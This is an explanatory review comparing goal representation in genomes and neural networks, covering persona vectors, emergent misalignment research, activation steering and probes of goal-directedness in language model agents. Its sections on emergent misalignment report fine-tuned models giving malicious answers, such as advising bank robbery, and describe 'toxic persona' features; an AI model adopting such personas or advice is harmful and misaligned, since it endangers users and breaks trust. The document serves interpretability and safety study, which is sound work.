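Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, distinguish how a system represents a goal from what the representation means. Suppose one agent assigns the values 0, 1 and 4 to three outcomes, and another assigns them 10, 12 and 18. Each of the second agent's values is twice the first agent's plus ten, so if both maximise expected value, they will make the same choices, even between gambles. Yet a search for the number 4 would find it only in the first agent.

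Some goals cannot take the form that a researcher expects. Reinforcement learning, a method that trains systems by rewarding them, usually represents a goal as a number for each choice. Suppose an agent picks a sock for its left foot and then one for its right, each black or white, and any matching pair is acceptable. If the reward for the second sock can't depend on the first, no rewards express this goal. Both matching pairs would have to score higher than both mixed pairs, but the two matching pairs together contain the same four choices as the two mixed pairs, so their total scores are equal. Abel and Ho describe a general theorem of this kind. An agent could therefore match its socks every day without containing per-choice rewards that express that goal.

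Behaviour puts some constraints on the mechanism that produces it. In an experiment that Abel and Ho describe, researchers move the water in a maze after a rat has learned where it is. If the rat keeps going to the old place, it has a habit, which a stored list of turns would be enough to produce. If it changes its route, something in its brain must have changed when the water moved, and something must turn this information into steps, though neither has to be in a single part of the brain.

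### The genome as a generative model

Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, argue that genomes and neural networks store information in a similar way. They compare the genome to a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and then reproduce them. Its encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers called latent variables, and its decoder turns the list back into an image. Given a new list, the decoder produces a new image of the same type, such as a picture of a horse that nobody has photographed.

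In this comparison, evolution is the encoder, the genome is the compressed description and the growing embryo is the decoder. The genome's sequences affect which molecules bind to one another and how strongly. Together these affinities steer development, without a separate part of the genome for each part of the body. Mitchell and Cheney use the biologist Conrad Waddington's picture of genes as pegs with ropes that pull a sheet of canvas into valleys. A cell rolls down the valleys towards its final type. Many pegs shape each valley, as many genes affect a polygenic trait, and each peg pulls in several places, as a pleiotropic gene affects several traits.

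Breeders can change one trait without changing all the others, which is puzzling if every gene affects many traits. Mitchell and Cheney explain this by "emergent modularity", in which a combination of variables can control one feature even if no single variable does. In the earlier example of zero genetic correlation, four variants all raise height, but two raise another trait and two lower it. A breeder who selects tall individuals makes all four height alleles more common. The effects on the other trait cancel, so only average height changes. Similarly, some networks that generate faces let users change a person's age or add glasses without changing the rest of the face.

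It is less clear which part of a network corresponds to the genome. In an autoencoder, the latent variables are activations, the numbers that the network computes from a particular input. They differ from image to image, while the weights stay the same. Mitchell and Cheney mostly compare the DNA sequence to the latent variables, but they also describe genes as nodes in a network whose connections have weights set by evolution. Two people are like two images from the same decoder in the first comparison, and like two slightly different networks in the second. The faces are evidence about latent variables, so they give more reason to expect compact goals in a network's activations than in its weights.

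### Where the comparison fails

Mitchell and Cheney point out some differences themselves. Each organism inherits a genome that evolution has already shaped, whereas a new network usually starts training from random weights. An embryo also builds its own decoder as it grows, and it relies on physics and chemistry that the genome doesn't specify.

Other differences between genomes and networks matter more for locating a trait. A genome-wide association study correlates natural genetic differences between people with differences in a trait. A single network has only one value for each weight, so there is nothing to correlate. But researchers with access to the network can read every weight exactly, change any of them, and run the same input again to compare the results. They can also retrain the network from an earlier stage. Geneticists can do some of this with cells in a dish, as in the experiments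 that turn genes down one at a time, but not with a whole person. Linkage disequilibrium is not an obstacle in networks, because a researcher can change one weight without changing its neighbours.

Heritability is a ratio of variances in a population, so it has no counterpart in a single network. One could create a population by training 1,000 networks with different starting weights and different data, then calculate how much of the variation in behaviour the starting weights explain. The result would depend on how much the weights and the data had been varied. If all the networks had the same starting weights, the weights would explain none of the variation. A single network therefore can't have missing heritability in the geneticists' sense, and the history of that problem provides little evidence about where a network's goals are.

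Genomes also share a coordinate system that separately trained networks lack. The position of rs1421085, a variant that affects fat cells, corresponds from one person's genome to another's. In a typical neural network, the units within a layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing the output, so a layer of ten units has 10!, or 3,628,800, equivalent orders. Weight number 500 in one network may therefore be unrelated to weight number 500 in another, and an association study across such networks would compare weights with different roles. Networks that begin as copies of one trained network are much easier to compare, because most units usually keep similar roles during further training.

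### Weights and activations

Suppose a layer receives 2,000 numbers, x, and computes 2,000 activations, h = Wx, where W is a table of 4 million weights. The activations define a point in a space with 2,000 dimensions. If v is a direction in this space, the point's position along it is:

v · h = Σᵢⱼ vᵢWᵢⱼxⱼ

The result is a single number, but all 4 million weights can contribute to it.

Training can also spread a simple change over every weight. Suppose it adds bᵢaⱼ to the weight in row i and column j of the table, where a and b are lists of 2,000 numbers each. The layer's output becomes:

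h = Wx + b(a · x)

The layer now measures how far the input points along a and shifts the activations along b by that amount. Restoring the old weights one at a time would have almost no effect at each step, but subtracting the shift from the activations would undo the whole change. A tendency can therefore be spread across many weights and still lie along a single direction in the activations.

This resembles the omnigenic model, in which many peripheral genes affect a trait only through core genes, but a core gene is a physical part of the genome, whereas a direction usually involves many units. A position along a direction is more like a polygenic score, since both are weighted sums. Researchers can change a network's position along a direction while it is running and observe what it does next, but changing a polygenic score on paper does nothing to the person.

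### An attempt to read tasks from raw weights

Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a network's goal can be recognised from its weights. They trained up to 1,000 simple linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved separating points drawn from two bell-shaped distributions, but the distributions' means and variances differed between the tasks.

A straight line could always separate the two groups, so every network could learn its task. Rajcic and Søgaard then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to identify a network's task from its raw weights. Neither kind did better than chance on networks it had not seen before. The researchers conclude that goals are not directly encoded, and that most pairs of goals cannot be told apart because so many sets of weights can produce each one. They concede that the classifiers' biases might explain the failure, but think the similar results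 from both kinds suggest a deeper reason.

The experiment doesn't show that the information is missing from the weights. The weights determine what a network does with any input, so anyone who has them can run the network on points from both tasks and see which set it sorts better. This reveals which task the network learned, provided the tasks require different answers. If the network sorts both sets equally well, its behaviour doesn't distinguish the two goals either, and the experiment's failure shows only that the tasks were too similar.

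A task can be encoded in a network's weights and still be hard to read from them. Suppose a network's output is b × a × x, where a is the weight before a hidden unit and b is the weight after it. One task requires ab = 1 and the other ab = −1. Training on the first task might produce weights (a, b) of (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and training on the second (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Neither weight is correlated with the task, but their product always identifies it. With many hidden units, the task depends on a sum of many such products, and a general-purpose classifier would have to learn this from at most 1,000 examples.

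The failure also looks unlike what a polygenic trait would produce. If 1,000 independent weights had small additive effects that together determined the task, the formula for the accuracy of polygenic scores suggests that a score fitted to 1,000 networks would explain about half of the variance. A linear classifier should then do much better than chance. Interactions between weights and the lack of matching positions across networks are more likely explanations than a large number of small effects. It would help to test the second classifier on the combined effect of all the layers instead of the separate weights. It would also help to study networks that pursue goals over several steps, since these only sorted points.

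### Personas as directions

Experiments on activations have found more compact results, mostly in language models, the networks behind chatbots. In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions that correspond to character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Researchers collect responses that show the trait and responses that do not, average the activations for each group and subtract:

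v = (average with the trait) − (average without it)

They can then strengthen the trait by adding a positive multiple of v to the activations while the model writes, or weaken it by adding a negative multiple. They can also monitor the trait without changing it by measuring the activations' position along v. According to *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), Chen and colleagues did this for flattery and for the tendency to make things up, and earlier work found a single direction that strongly affects whether a model refuses a request.

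*The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the helpful character that language models adopt by default to one direction as well. Some prompts are designed to push a model away from the assistant end of this axis, and some ordinary conversations do so without anyone intending it. The weights stay the same throughout, so they don't fix a model's position on the axis, but they do determine how that position changes in response to a conversation.

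The most closely studied case is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that the language model GPT-4o began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions after they trained it further on code with security flaws. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. One model trained on bad advice about cars suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

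The team at OpenAI looked for what had changed inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a long list, each with its own direction. From 2.1 million features, the team selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after the harmful training. They steered the model along each of these directions and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding one of these features made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. The feature with the strongest effect was most active in text from morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature.

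 It was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined.

The ten features were the strongest of 1,000 candidates, so finding them doesn't rule out a role for other features, just as finding the first significant loci for height didn't rule out a role for the rest of the genome. The steering results are still much stronger evidence than an association, because changing the feature changed the behaviour. The researchers also found emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning, which gives a model only a score for each answer. Scores could hardly specify a malicious character in detail, so the researchers suggest the training draws on a representation the model already has.

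Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, investigated where such representations come from. In four open-weight models, steering a single feature produced misaligned answers in up to 62% of cases, and steering in the opposite direction returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that harmful training strengthens characters a model has already learned from ordinary text.

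However, a malicious character is not quite a goal. Wang and colleagues used 44 prompts and counted the answers that expressed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. This method doesn't test whether a model would keep pursuing an aim after its first attempt failed, as the rat does when it finds a new route to the water.

### Whether misaligned models share a direction

If all emergent misalignment came from one direction, researchers could look for that direction in any new model. Soligo and colleagues reported evidence for a shared direction in 2025. They extracted misalignment directions from models trained on different harmful datasets and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Most similarities were above 0.8, and a direction from one model could suppress misalignment in another.

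Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the similarity arose because all the datasets consisted of bad advice. In one model family, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those from medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. In another, the direction for bad medical advice was closer to one for harmless but unpopular tastes in art and music (0.80) than to one for the same medical content rewritten as code (0.46). The directions evidently reflect the format of the training data as well as its harmfulness.

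A low cosine similarity between two directions doesn't rule out a shared component. Suppose each direction is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a dataset-specific part of length 3, with all the parts at right angles to one another. The cosine similarity is then 1/(1 + 3²), or 0.1. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, acknowledge that directions of this kind may include differences in content and style. But Li and colleagues also removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, and its misalignment increased. A shared component would not explain that, because removing even a little of it should have reduced the misalignment.

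Li and colleagues also found that misalignment was uneven across prompts. They used each model's activations before harmful training to measure how far each of 822 prompts was from the training data. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more malicious answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and maliciousness. This average somewhat overstates the relationship because they chose the best layer of each model, but the pattern appeared in many layers. It did not appear when they instead told a model to play an evil character. Harmful training therefore does not simply switch a model to one evil character in all situations.

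Haseeb and Tahir looked for shared components instead of shared directions. They trained three copies of a small language model, one on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports recommendations. They examined attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. For each copy, they ranked 368 heads by how much each moved the original model's activations towards the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. If the rankings had been random, the expected number of such heads would have been 368 × (5/368)³, or about 0.001.

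The researchers then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model. They compared this with replacing randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
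| Sports recommendations | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

A few heads therefore had a large effect, but more than half of the misalignment from medical advice remained. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. All three copies came from the same original model and learned from advice in a similar format, so they are more like siblings than unrelated people. A model trained from scratch, or on insecure code, might not use corresponding heads.

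"Misalignment" may cover several traits, as some psychiatric diagnoses probably do. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight models after training on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models towards and away from misalignment. The internal changes that earlier work had treated as signs of misalignment did not consistently follow the behaviour. Compact descriptions of misalignment can be useful within one family of models and datasets, but the evidence for a single direction common to all families is weak.

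### Reading a goal and changing it

Finding information about a goal in a network is different from finding what makes the network pursue the goal. In a 2023 study of facts rather than goals, Hase and colleagues found that the layers where a language model seemed to store a fact did not predict the layers where editing it worked best. Researchers therefore need more than evidence about where a model holds information to decide where to intervene.

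In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap for goals. They gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The grids measured from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and some had many walls. The model's moves were less accurate on larger and more complicated grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

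The team then trained classifiers to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. A non-linear classifier identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On 11 × 11 grids, it identified 76%, compared with 39% for a linear classifier. The non-linear classifier's top prediction for the goal's location was, on average, less than two steps from the real one. The activations therefore contained an approximate map, including the approximate location of the goal.

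This map helped explain the model's mistakes. Moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one 58% of the time, on average. Some of these matches must be coincidences, because two of the four moves are often equally good on an open grid. Still, a move towards the wrong square can be evidence that the model has a poor map, not that it isn't pursuing the goal.

Changing the model's moves by replacing its activations was harder than reading the map from them. Arghal and colleagues took activations from a run in which the goal or the agent was in a different place and inserted them into the original run. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at the words describing the grid or immediately before the answer. Replacing the activations in a single layer, at the positions where the classifiers had read the map,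 had no effect. The model may have kept copies of the information elsewhere, or the classifiers may have read a copy that the model did not use. The researchers describe these tests as preliminary and do not claim to have found what causes the moves.

Even a successful change of this kind would show only where the model represents the goal's location. That location comes from the prompt and changes with every grid, while the tendency to approach whichever square the prompt calls the goal comes from the weights and stays the same. To find the source of that tendency, researchers would have to make a change that stops the model from using the map but leaves the map intact.

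The model also had tendencies that someone who knew only its instructions would not have predicted. When the grid contained a key but no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

A system may also pursue a goal without a lasting representation of it. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on mice whose brain cells tracked progress through a task. This tracking could guide behaviour without an explicit representation of the goal. Something similar may happen in the grid experiment. After the model had written out its reasoning, the classifiers reconstructed the map less accurately (60% of squares, down from 75%) but predicted the next move more accurately (66%, up from 42%). A search for the goal just before the model acts might find mostly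 the next move.

### Goals that persist after further training

Networks often go through several stages of training with different aims, so a goal from an early stage might survive in the weights. Brown and Young (*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) studied this in small networks that learned to find coloured shapes in mazes. Some networks had one target throughout, such as a red cross, and others had a second target in a later stage. Brown and Young then placed pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which object each network reached first.

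The agents mostly had consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects, although nothing in their training required this. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent. In 90% of the pairs they had held back, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. After training on a second target, agents still valued features of the first, even if the second lacked those features.

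To explain this, Brown and Young modelled each agent's preferences with ten latent variables, roughly one for each colour and shape. In the simplest version, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the values of the target's features equally until they reach a fixed total. Suppose this total is 2 and all values start at zero. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. A red ring then already has a value of 1 because it is red, so training on it next adds only 0.5 each to red and ring. Diamond now has a value of 1 and ring 0.5, so the agent will usually prefer a diamond to a ring of the same new colour, although its most recent training was on rings.

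In the full model, some features can have more influence than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another. Brown and Young fitted the model's 57 parameters to the behaviour of 298 agents. When they fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the order of training was almost as accurate, so the order mattered less than the example suggests.

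Each agent has 4.8 million weights, so ten variables are a compact description of its preferences. But Brown and Young inferred these variables from the agents' training and behaviour and did not look for them inside the networks. Like SNP heritability, the variables summarise an effect without locating it. A researcher could look for a direction in the activations that matches the value of diamonds, reduce the activity along it, and see whether the agent stops choosing diamonds but can still find its way to a ring.
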